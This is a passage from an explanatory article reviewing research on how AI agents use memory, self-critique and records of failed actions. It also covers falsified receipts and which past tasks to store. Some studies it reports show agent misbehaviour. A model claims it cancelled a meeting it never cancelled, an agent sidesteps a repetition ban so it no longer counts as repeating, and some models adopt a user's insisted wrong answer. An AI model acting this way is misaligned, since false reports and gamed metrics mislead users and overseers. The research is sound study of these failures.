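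Lu and colleagues print part of a real sequence from the hospital records of a patient with leukemia. On the fifth visit, the patient came in for a first cycle of chemotherapy. The model predicted leukemia in remission, but the disease had returned. The critic identified the error, and the new memory included an instruction to favor active disease over remission when choosing a diagnosis. That instruction would have corrected this prediction, but it could mislead the model if the patient later went into remission. The final memory also lists heart failure as a recurring condition on visits 1, 3 and 5, but the true diagnoses printed for the first visit do not include it. The printed list may be abridged, but if the entry is false, the memory would still present it to the model in the same way as a true one.

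### Updated memory against the whole history

Lu and colleagues tested the loop on three kinds of sequence: diagnoses over a patient's successive hospital visits, daily weather, and closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index. For comparison, they gave the same models only the latest input, the full history, or a growing list of summaries that are never revised. The table shows the share of hospital visits for which three Llama models named the right primary diagnosis.

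| What the model received | 3B model | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | 0.1958 | 0.2797 | 0.3287 |
| Full history | 0.3357 | 0.3497 | 0.4126 |
| Growing list of summaries | 0.4126 | 0.4336 | 0.4615 |
| Rewritten memory, critic given the true answers | 0.4545 | 0.5524 | 0.5804 |

With the rewritten memory, a 3B-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.4545, beating a 70B model that had the full history (0.4126). The full-history prompt included the outcomes of earlier visits, so missing information does not explain the difference. Most of the 3B model's gain came from summaries, which raised its accuracy by 7.7 points, while feedback with rewriting added 4.2. A list of summaries alone was enough for it to match the 70B model with full history. Feedback mattered more in the 8B model, where it added 11.9 points to the 8.4 from summaries.

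The small models may also have had help from a much stronger one. Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all evaluations by a language model, which may have included the written critiques given to the 3B model. In the clinical task, the update prompt also contained the patient's actual history from all previous visits, so the model could restore a diagnosis that an earlier rewrite had dropped, which it could not do if the memory were built only from its own last version.

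The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On the weather task, the growing list of summaries gave the best result, 0.8322, compared with 0.8252 for the best rewritten memory. On stock prices, memory size mattered a great deal. With a context limit of 512 tokens, the 8B model's mean absolute error was 1.564, worse than the 1.499 with only the latest input. At 4,096 tokens, the error fell to 1.287.

Most of the gain disappeared when the loop of predicting, criticizing and rewriting ran without the true answers. When a model judged the 8B model's diagnoses instead, accuracy fell from 0.5524 to 0.3077, below both the full history (0.3497) and plain summaries (0.4336). On the weather task, the model-judged version scored 0.7203, the same as the full history. Lu and colleagues write that the model-judged version still significantly outperformed the model without history, but on stock prices its error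 was larger (1.545 against 1.499).

Lu and colleagues also report that after a wrong diagnosis, the model diagnosed the next visit correctly 54.8% of the time, which they describe as self-healing. But the next visit is a new question, and a model that gets 55% of visits right would show about the same figure if its errors were independent. This figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the memory helped the model correct its errors.

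### Self-correction without external feedback

Self-Refine appeared in 2023, and later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues questioned self-criticism in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When they asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside information, accuracy did not improve and often fell. They also found that some earlier successes had depended on experimenters using the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

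Whether revision raises or lowers accuracy can depend on which answers the program sends back. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a round of revision fixes 6 of the 30 wrong answers but changes 10 of the 70 right ones to wrong. Accuracy falls to 66%. If the program uses the true answers to send back only the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 76%, even though the model is no better at revising.

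In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no convincing demonstration that a model could correct itself using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, and large-scale training for self-correction could also make it work.

The evidence is mixed on whether models trained to reason at length do better, even though they learn to check their work and backtrack. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models that wrote hints for themselves and then answered again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4%, and reasoning models gained no more than models trained only to follow instructions. Many of the hints were too general, contradicted themselves or had no real content.

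Much of the difficulty is knowing which answers to doubt. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) tested this on four reasoning models that work with images, by adding a line to a model's reasoning in which it stops to check whether its clues conflict. Adding the line to reasoning traces chosen at random or by length changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points from a baseline of 62.9%. Adding it to traces that a detector chose because they seemed to contain a real conflict raised accuracy by 1.7 points. A more specific hint on those traces added another 2.4 points, and this selective method also made fewer correct answers wrong than adding the generic line to every trace.

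### How much of the benefit comes from the content of a hint

A hint can help because of the information in it, or only because it makes the model recheck its work. Separating these effects requires a placebo. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The method proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a correction there, and checks whether the outcome changes. The study also tested how well agents corrected errors after different hints. According to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), agents corrected 35.6% of errors with no hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 78.7% with a correct hint.

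The correct hint produced an improvement of 43.1 points, while the placebo, which contained no useful diagnosis, produced 10.7, about a quarter as much. An extra note may prompt the model to reread its work or suggest that something is wrong. The remaining 32.4 points came from the content of the correct hint. Without the placebo, researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to the diagnosis. So an agent's improvement after writing itself a reflection does not show that the reflection was accurate.

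The size of the placebo effect depends on the setting. Pakhomov and colleagues ran their own test with agents that fill in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, added a note to the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. Adding a neutral note made no detectable difference, and agents given one got 51% of the next few squares right. When a note of the same length named the mistake and gave the correct value, they got 66% right. Of that 15-point gain, 11.6 points came from the square whose value the note supplied and 3.6 points from the other squares, so the agents mainly applied the answer they were given.

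Diagnoses that don't include the answer have weaker effects. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 problems it had failed. It solved 18.5% of them with a diagnosis of its error and 15.1% without one. Only 32.9% of the failures had an equation that the researchers could identify as false, and in about half of these it was the first step, so at most 16% of failures had a correct beginning worth keeping. In the rest, the model had to solve the whole problem again, having just failed it.

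The kind of diagnosis that helps most also varies by task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared a retry note with no content against three hints drawn from a diagnosis of the failed run. On Tau2Bench, a successor to τ-bench, all three hints beat the empty note, and naming the final failure helped most. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, hints about specific errors helped more than a statement of the failure. Research agents must recheck their evidence and reasoning, and knowing that the final answer is wrong gives them little idea of where to start.

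### Anchoring on an earlier answer

The loop also feeds the model's previous prediction back to it, and that prediction may be wrong. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested how strongly models hold on to such an answer. They asked four open models hard research questions without documents and kept the questions each model got wrong, which gave 1,843 model-question pairs. They then put the model's own wrong answer into a new conversation and asked again, with different amounts of evidence.

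With no evidence, models that committed to an answer repeated the earlier answer 84% of the time when the conversation presented it as a guess and 95% when it presented it as definite. These figures overstate the effect of the earlier answer, because models would often repeat a mistake even without seeing it, and the study did not rerun that condition. But the confident wording alone raised the rate by 11 points.

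A clearer case comes from Gemma-4-31B. It declined to answer 383 questions when it was given passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, with no earlier answer in the conversation. When the conversation included its own confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of those questions. This made it more consistent with its earlier answers but no more accurate, and it replaced useful admissions of ignorance with errors.

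Models mostly stopped repeating their earlier wrong answer when they were given passages that contained the correct one. The table shows the results when models had those passages and also saw their wrong answer stated with confidence. The last column is for a different test, in which a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

| Model | Repeated its wrong answer | Change in accuracy | Change when a user insisted |
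|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.6% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.0% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 27.5% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Given the evidence, three of the four models almost entirely stopped repeating their own errors. Nemotron often still repeated its error, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. When a user pressed for a wrong answer, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed, while Nemotron adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

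Agents that have to find the evidence themselves do worse. Pagadala and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and 100 questions. A wrong earlier answer raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy changed much less, falling from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and rising from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. A correct earlier answer raised accuracy to 46% for Qwen3.5 and 34% for Nemotron. Retaining an earlier answer therefore made both agents more likely to repeat it, but reliably improved accuracy only when that answer was correct.

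In a smaller test, the experimenters placed a passage in the agent's context that settled the question, but the agent did not always correct itself. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit, then returned no answer.

A good forecaster updates as new evidence arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family either the latest news item on a question or all the items so far, in order. The full sequence brought no consistent improvement, and the larger models often became worse at moving their forecasts in the same direction as the human reference. The experiment varied the retained news but did not show models their own earlier forecasts, so it does not measure anchoring. It does suggest that a longer record of evidence can make updating harder.

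### Reflections in the context or in the weights

If a model gives too little weight to a note in its context, training it on the same lesson might work better. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, compared notes in context directly with training. Their agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, attempted the 165 validation tasks of GAIA. A verifier reported which attempts had failed and the broad type of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, but not the correct answer.

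After a failure, the agent reflected on its trajectory and wrote as many as 24 short examples of better procedure. The program then used them to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that it can load or remove without changing the original weights. Writing the examples and training the adapter took about eight minutes on one high-end processor. The agent retried the task with the adapter loaded. If it failed again, the program removed the adapter and ran the original model on the task one last time.

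Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, or from 64 tasks to 92. The method acted only on attempts that the verifier had marked as failures, so it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Part of the gain came from trying again. When Kansal and colleagues gave the original model three independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any succeeded, accuracy rose by 10.9 points without any lesson. Of the 28 tasks that their method recovered, the adapters accounted for 21 and the final plain retry for the other seven.

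Training reflections into the agent's weights scored 10.3 points higher than placing them in its context. If that gap is measured from the final 55.8%, the agent with reflections in context scored about 45.5%, below the 49.7% from three plain attempts. The comparison is rough because the methods may have used different numbers of attempts, but it provides no evidence that reading its own reflection helped this agent more than starting fresh would have.

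The method's advantage over plain retrying varied across task sets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it reached 66.3%, against 65.3% for plain retrying with a similar number of attempts. On 100 browser tasks, it solved 54, while three plain attempts solved 55.

Retrying saves nothing for later attempts, however, and stored lessons gave more consistent results when tasks were repeated. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. The agent succeeded all three times on 35 tasks with the adapters that stored these lessons, and on 18 with plain retrying. Of the repairs that worked the first time, 67% kept working through the third with the adapters, compared with 43% with plain retrying. The adapters did not help with every failure, and they worked better when the lesson matched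 the task. On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of failures, but only 9.6% when the experimenters deliberately loaded the least similar adapter, which was less than a plain second attempt recovered.

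## Recording a mistake in the history

When an agent's action fails, the program around the model usually appends the action word for word to the model's context, followed by the error message. This practice was introduced in 2022 with an agent design called ReAct, and most agent programs still use it. In the water-bottle case, the next context would contain the full refund command, including "credit card", then the message that the payment method was not found. The message is reliable external feedback, but the entry also repeats the exact text of the wrong action, and the model tends to continue patterns in its context.

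### Measuring whether a failure record helps

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which of these two effects is stronger. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the action that fails and o the error message. The *corrective gain* of the record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o)

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly a when its context is C. G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the failed action again, as designers intend, and negative if it makes the model more likely to do so.

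To see where a negative gain comes from, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply n, such as "Call recorded", and split the change in two:

copying term = log π(a | C + a + n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C + a + o) − log π(a | C + a + n)

−G = copying term + meaning term

The copying term is the effect of having the action's text in the context with no information about how it went. The meaning term is the further effect of marking it as a failure. If a model used the error message as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the copying term was 9.91 and the meaning term 4.00, so G was −13.91. The error message made repetition more likely still. (The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.)

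Gumaan ran this test on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and calendars. Each failing call was a correct call with one error introduced, such as a renamed argument or a badly formatted date, so every model was tested on the same errors. G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats, or about −1.03 per token of the action. This multiplies each token's probability by about 2.8 (Gumaan calls this a factor of 2.8 in the odds). The copying term accounted for 83% of the total. The rest came from the meaning term, which had the wrong sign here, plausibly because an error message must repeat the names of the tool and the argument.

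The failed call's share of the probability among four candidate actions (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones) rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With *greedy decoding*, where the program always takes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

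As expected, copying also raised the log-probability of the correct call, which usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value. The increase was 4.3 nats, but the failed call gained about four times as much. The pattern also held when three of the models repaired short Python programs and saw the interpreter's real error messages, with a loss of again about one nat per token. The error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was typically about 61 times as large.

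Gumaan also varied the message with two of the models. Neither shortening it to a bare category nor expanding it to name the correct argument made a detectable difference. Quoting the failed call again inside the message, as Python's error reports do with the offending line, made repetition more likely by 0.71 nats. The increase was 3.33 nats when the history showed the same call failing twice, so an agent that has already repeated a failed call becomes more likely to repeat it again.

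### Four remedies

The program can record that a call failed without keeping the call's text. In Gumaan's first remedy, it replaces the call with a short *description*, which might say that the first attempt to find a contact failed because the tool did not recognize an argument name. The program can write this from its own error code, without calling a model. Descriptions removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's probability across the six models. In the two-model test, a bare notice that the first attempt had failed did at least as well as a full description, so most of the benefit came from removing the call's text. Knowing why the call failed may still help the model choose a better action.

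The second remedy is a *ban* at decoding. The program stores each failed string and blocks its final token whenever the model has written everything before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often begins the same way. A third option is to tell the model in its instructions not to repeat a failed call, but this raised the probability of repetition by 0.07 nats, a statistically insignificant change. A fourth is to delete the failed step from the history.

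Gumaan then had Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. In the table, the repeat rate is the share of failed actions that exactly matched an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counts as ending in a loop if the agent repeated an action and then ran out of steps.

| What the program did after a failure | Tasks solved | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop |
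|---|---|---|---|
| Appended the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the call but banned its text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used a description and a ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The description and the ban reduced repetition, although with so few tasks the effect of the description alone could be due to chance. Neither helped the agent solve more tasks. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the gain, and Gumaan offers no mechanism for it. A bigger problem for this model than repetition was writing prose instead of a tool call, which it did in 18% of its actions. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

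An agent can stop repeating itself and still be stuck. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the number correctly, then wrote a malformed save command and repeated it until it ran out of steps. Under the ban, it wrote the same command but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Each version counted as a new action, so this run had a repeat rate of zero. The repeat rates under the ban therefore probably understate how often the agent was stuck.

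Deleting the failed step gave by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the context that produced the error, and a model that decodes greedily will write the same action whenever it gets the same context. An agent stuck on its second step makes five failed attempts, four of them repeats, so a rate of 80% is about what endless loops would produce.

Gumaan's earlier measurements would have suggested the opposite, because the failed call had a probability of only 0.06 before the attempt. But the experimenter chose those errors, and most were calls the model was unlikely to make. When the agent acts for itself, the failed call is the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and deleting it from the context makes it the most probable call again. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it, but should differ by something other than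 the failed action.

### The case for clearing the context

Other researchers recommend deletion. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries a task of T steps, where a single wrong step fails the attempt. On the first attempt, each step goes wrong with probability ε₀. The failed attempt then stays in the context and raises the error rate to ε₁ on every later attempt. The chance of completing an attempt is p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after that. The agent fails overall only if all K attempts fail, so

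P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

If the program clears the context before each retry, every attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ. Clearing always gives better results in this model, but only because Yang assumes that a failed attempt in the context lowers the chance of success.

The evidence for that assumption comes from published scores of Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent and every problem equally hard, three attempts would have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%, which is 17.4 percentage points above the published score. Yang treats the attempts as sharing a context and finds that a success rate of p₁ = 0.113 for each attempt after a failure reproduces the 81.2%. With eight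 steps per problem, the error rate per step rises about 7.1-fold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

The model would fit exactly whatever had caused the shortfall, because it has one free parameter and only one figure left to match. Differences in difficulty between problems would also explain the scores. An agent that can never solve 19% of the problems, and solves each of the others 94% of the time, would score 76% on one attempt and 81% within three without any contamination. Two other agents in Yang's paper, USEagent and OpenHands, started each attempt afresh, yet their scores after five attempts fell even further below the prediction for independent attempts, by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which the model leaves out. The Verdent scores could have the same explanation, so they do not show that clearing the context would have helped.

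Yang and Gumaan disagree about what happens when an agent retries with a cleared context. In Yang's model, the retry succeeds with probability p₀. Under greedy decoding in an unchanged environment, the agent repeats the same attempt and has no chance of success. Many agents instead *sample*, choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a second attempt can differ from the first. Gumaan says the result for deletion is specific to deterministic decoding, though a weaker version should hold for agents that sample with little randomness. Fresh starts can work when the attempts differ, as plain retrying did for Kansal and colleagues on GAIA.

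### Evidence from larger models

Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Within each model family, the larger model had the smaller loss because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

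Failed attempts in the context still reduce larger models' accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy fell by 10% to 20% in most of the open models. On one set of competition mathematics, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

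These models tended to reuse the structure of the old answer rather than simply repeat it. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and a solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. The models' new trees were more similar to the wrong one than the trees they produced from scratch were. Banning the exact text of a failed attempt would not prevent this kind of copying.

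Cheng and colleagues also tried filtering the earlier solution before the model used it. In the more reliable version, the model first sketched a strategy without seeing the earlier solution, then kept only the steps from it that seemed correct and useful. GPT-OSS-120B scored 58% on hard science questions with no earlier solution, 36% with a wrong one and 55% with the filtered version. In a few cases, filtering beat starting from scratch, which suggests that a failed attempt can contain work worth keeping. Nemotron-32B, for example, went from 80% to 92% on a set of mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error in an earlier solution. Its accuracy on another set of mathematics problems rose from 18% to 41%, compared with 52% when it had no earlier solution. However, the trained model made less use of correct solutions.

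Deletion helped in a direct test on an agent. Wang and colleagues, who had inserted failures into ALFWorld histories, also removed existing failures from Qwen3-8B's histories. Removing the latest failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. The two deletions were tested on different histories, and deletion also shortened the context, so these gains are not purely the effect of removing errors. The context left after deletion may explain why the results differ from Gumaan's. The latest failure could lie several steps back, with successful steps after it, in which case removing it would create a context the model had never seen instead of restoring the one that caused the error.

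Raw success rates make failed calls look far more damaging. In the same study, GPT-5.1 completed 81% of ALFWorld tasks when it made no failed calls and 33% when it made at least one. Much of that gap may exist because hard tasks cause both failed calls and failed runs.

### When the mistake has changed the world

A call that the environment rejects usually changes nothing, so the program can describe, ban or delete it without misrepresenting the state of the task. Other mistaken calls are accepted and do change the state. Suppose the returns agent refunds the lamp that the customer asked to exchange, and the shop pays the refund without an error message. Deleting that step from the history would not reverse the refund, so the history would no longer match the state of the task.

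Pakhomov and colleagues therefore distinguish the *record*, everything the agent is shown about what happened, from the *world*, the state its actions produced. They call the environment's reply to an action a *receipt*. In their first experiment, the grid test, models took over from another agent in 319 runs after it had entered a wrong value. The experimenters measured *recovery*, the share of the next few unfinished squares (usually three) that were right when the run ended. A truthful note with the correct value raised recovery to 66%, from 51% with a neutral note. The experimenters also left some histories unedited and falsified others. In a falsified history, the agent's own action and its receipt both showed the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. In the shop, this would be like a history showing an exchange when the customer had received a refund.

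Recovery was 50% with the unedited history but only 44% with the falsified one. To compare the two edits, Pakhomov and colleagues subtracted the effect of the falsification from the effect of the truthful note, each measured against its own control:

(66 − 51) − (44 − 50) = 15 + 6 = 21 points

The published figure is 22 because it comes from unrounded rates, which give 21.63.

The falsified history caused a 6.4-point loss even though it contained the correct value, which suggests that the agents don't simply copy correct values from their context. Perhaps they treat the history as a list of what is left to do and don't return to a square that it shows as finished. But the falsified square accounted for only 2.3 points of the loss. The other 4.1 points came from squares that the edit did not touch, and the study does not explain them.

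In a separate set of runs on the same 319 states, the experimenters corrected the grid as well as falsifying the history to hide the old mistake. On average, the falsified history then did no detectable harm, but it did not help either. GPT-5.5 still did 5.5 points worse with it than with the original history.

A note that identified the wrong action and the wrong value but omitted the correct value produced no detectable improvement over a neutral note. In the same set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the correct value, which a real agent's program often won't have.

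The falsified history and the truthful note differ in more than truth. The note was a message from the user that left the wrong value visible and indicated that work remained. The falsification changed the value in the agent's own action, which removed both the visible error and the indication that work remained. Testing a false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own action would separate these differences, but the study included neither. Most runs used all 24 permitted steps, which may have affected the size of the gap, although it was already 26 points after six steps.

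### The same receipt in two different worlds

The second experiment used AppWorld and varied the state of the app's database as well as the record. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after its first successful change to an app's data, such as creating a draft email. They then restored the database to its state before or after the change, and showed the next agent either the original success receipt or an error message stating that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations on 65 kinds of task, for 1,040 runs in all. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

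| Receipt in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

When the change was absent, a false success receipt lowered task success by 17 points compared with a true failure receipt. When the change was present, the true success receipt raised it by about 10 points. The difference between these two effects shows how much the value of a success receipt depends on the world:

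(49 − 38) − (28 − 45) = 11 + 17 = 28 points

Again, rounding accounts for the one-point gap from the published 27, since the unrounded rates give 27.31.

With six more models added, the estimate was positive for all eight and clearly above zero for all but GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was among the most affected. When the change was absent, it completed 53% of tasks after a true failure receipt and 12% after a false success receipt. GPT-4o-mini sent the same request again in more than half of its runs, whichever receipt it had and whether or not the change was present.

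A false failure receipt can cause an agent to repeat an action, which in the shop could mean issuing a second refund. In 40 of the 65 kinds of task, the original action had added a row to a database. When the receipt falsely showed failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the receipt correctly showed success. GPT-5.5 did so in 19% of runs with the false receipt and 11% with the correct one.

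The agents often noticed the state of the database and did not rely on receipts alone. After a success receipt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in 10% when it was there. Only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, and that statement may have prompted some of the duplicate actions whether or not it was true.

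In both experiments, the researchers created the disagreement between the record and the world, so the results do not show how often agents encounter one. In the grid task, it also arose without intervention. Agents declared 1,074 of the 1,350 original runs finished, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts accurately recorded what the agents had written, but the agents wrongly treated a confirmed value as a correct one. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 successful changes in the original runs had taken effect.

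### Retrying, compacting and handing over

When retrying after a rejected action, the program can replace the failed text with a short description, ban the exact text, or do both. These changes add almost no overhead. The evidence that they reduce repetition comes from very small models, which did not solve more tasks as a result. Clearing the context makes sense when something else, such as sampling, will make the next attempt different and the failed attempt contains little worth keeping. Otherwise, it is better to keep a filtered version of the attempt, though producing one takes at least twice as much computation. Gumaan warns that an agent that stops repeating itself will try new actions, which may do more damage in a live system than a loop would. Agents still need step limits and confirmation before irreversible actions.

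If the failed attempt changed something, the program needs to identify the change before it edits the history. It can undo the change and then return to an earlier history, so that the history still matches the actual situation. If it can't undo the change, it should record what happened and what remains to be done. For the lamp, it could write that the customer asked for an exchange but received a refund, and that the exchange is still outstanding. This describes the effect without copying the original command, which is consistent with both Gumaan's results and those of Pakhomov and colleagues, although neither study tested the combination.

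Compaction keeps or drops the records of many steps at once. A summarizer can safely drop the text of rejected calls, but it should keep a record of every action that changed the outside world, including the wrong ones. If an agent refunded a lamp by mistake, "Lamp handled" would be a harmful summary because it makes unfinished work look finished. Pakhomov and colleagues altered one receipt or added one note at a time and did not test a complete compaction method. They recommend saving an agent's exact state partway through a task, then letting it continue from that state with the original history and with the compacted one, so the developer can compare how often each version completes the task.

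A model that takes over from another has only the record as evidence of what its predecessor did. All the grid runs were handoffs of this kind, with other models continuing after mistakes by Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna. In AppWorld, GPT-5.5 continued its own earlier work and the other seven models continued GPT-5.5's. The large effect of a single false receipt suggests that the program should check recorded changes against the live system before the handoff and correct any false receipts. For the returns agent, the program would look up the lamp's order and include its current status, so that the next model doesn't assume an exchange that never happened or issue the refund again.

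## Deciding which past tasks to store and delete

When the returns agent finishes a case, its program can keep the record for later customers or discard it. If the program keeps a wrong record, the agent may copy the error in later cases, and the program may then store those results too.

### How a memory bank works

A *memory bank* is a collection of past tasks, each paired with what the agent did. Xiong and colleagues write it as

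D = {(q₁, e₁), …, (q_N, e_N)}

where q is a task and e is its *execution*, meaning the code, plan or answer that the agent produced. For each new task, the program goes through four steps:

1. It retrieves the K pairs whose tasks are most similar to the new one and puts them into the context as worked examples. To measure similarity, it usually compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists.
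2. The model produces an execution.
3. An evaluator scores the new pair, and the program either adds it to the bank or discards it.
4. A deletion rule checks the stored pairs, and the program removes those that meet its condition.

Evaluation is the hardest step. If the evaluator admits to memory every refund that the shop's system accepted, it would include one for a lamp that the customer wanted to exchange, and the agent might then refund the next customer who wants an exchange.

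### Four admission rules

Xiong and colleagues compared rules for choosing which past tasks to store, using their three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. The health-records agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about a hospital database, with four retrieved examples per question. The driving agent planned 2,000 short trajectories with one example each, and a plan counted as a success if it stayed close enough to the path in the data. The intrusion agent sorted 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack, with three examples each.

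Each agent began with 100 or 180 records. Under the first rule, these records never changed. Under the second, the program added every result. Under the third, a language model chose which results to add. Under the fourth, the program added a result only if it matched the true answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

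| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model as filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| True answer as filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Storing everything gave the worst result for all three agents, though for the intrusion agent the difference from a fixed bank was only three tasks. The model filter nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy compared with a fixed bank, but it made the driving agent worse and hardly affected the intrusion agent. No agent ran without examples, so the experiment can't show whether a bank full of errors is worse than no memory.

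The filter for the health-records agent was very crude, admitting a result whenever the agent signaled that it had finished the task. About 1,780 results passed, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the admitted results were wrong. Accuracy was still more than twice as high as with no filter, perhaps because the filter kept out runs that never reached an answer.

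The 2026 conference version of the study tested better filters. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, gives its figures:

| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 16.75% | 40.11% | 71.50% |
| Store everything | 13.05% | 32.32% | 59.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini as filter | 26.19% | 36.92% | 74.00% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as filter | 32.21% | 40.01% | 68.80% |
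| GPT-4.1-mini trained on 300 labeled cases | 34.66% | 47.37% | 79.50% |
| True answer as filter | 38.50% | 51.00% | 85.40% |

The intrusion results changed most from the 2025 preprint. Filtering against the true answer beat the fixed bank by 14 points, up from 3, so the preprint's near-tie probably depended on details of its setup. On intrusion, the stronger of the two untrained judges did worse than both the weaker one and the fixed bank. Only the trained judge beat the fixed bank for all three agents.

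The conference version also added a synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden linear function, which let the researchers set the quality of the records exactly. When the program stored predictions with an error of up to 1.6, the agent succeeded on 63.18% of tasks. Lowering the limit to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 raised this to 65.78%, 67.35% and 70.95%. With a fixed bank of correct answers, the agent succeeded on 67.53% of tasks, so adding records helped only under the strictest limit.

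### How errors spread from task to task

These results come from experience-following, an agent's tendency to produce output similar to a stored output when the new task is similar to the stored one. The effect gets stronger as the bank grows, because a larger bank contains closer matches for each new task. In the driving experiment, the agents with growing banks produced trajectories more like their retrieved examples than the agent with the fixed bank did. When the program stored everything, the agent therefore became more consistent with its own past, while its success rate fell by 8 points.

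*Error propagation* is the effect of a stored error on later outputs that use it. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when its retrieved example is right and on 30% when it is wrong. It starts with a bank of correct examples and succeeds 80% of the time. If the program stores all of these results and the agent draws its next examples from them, its success rate becomes

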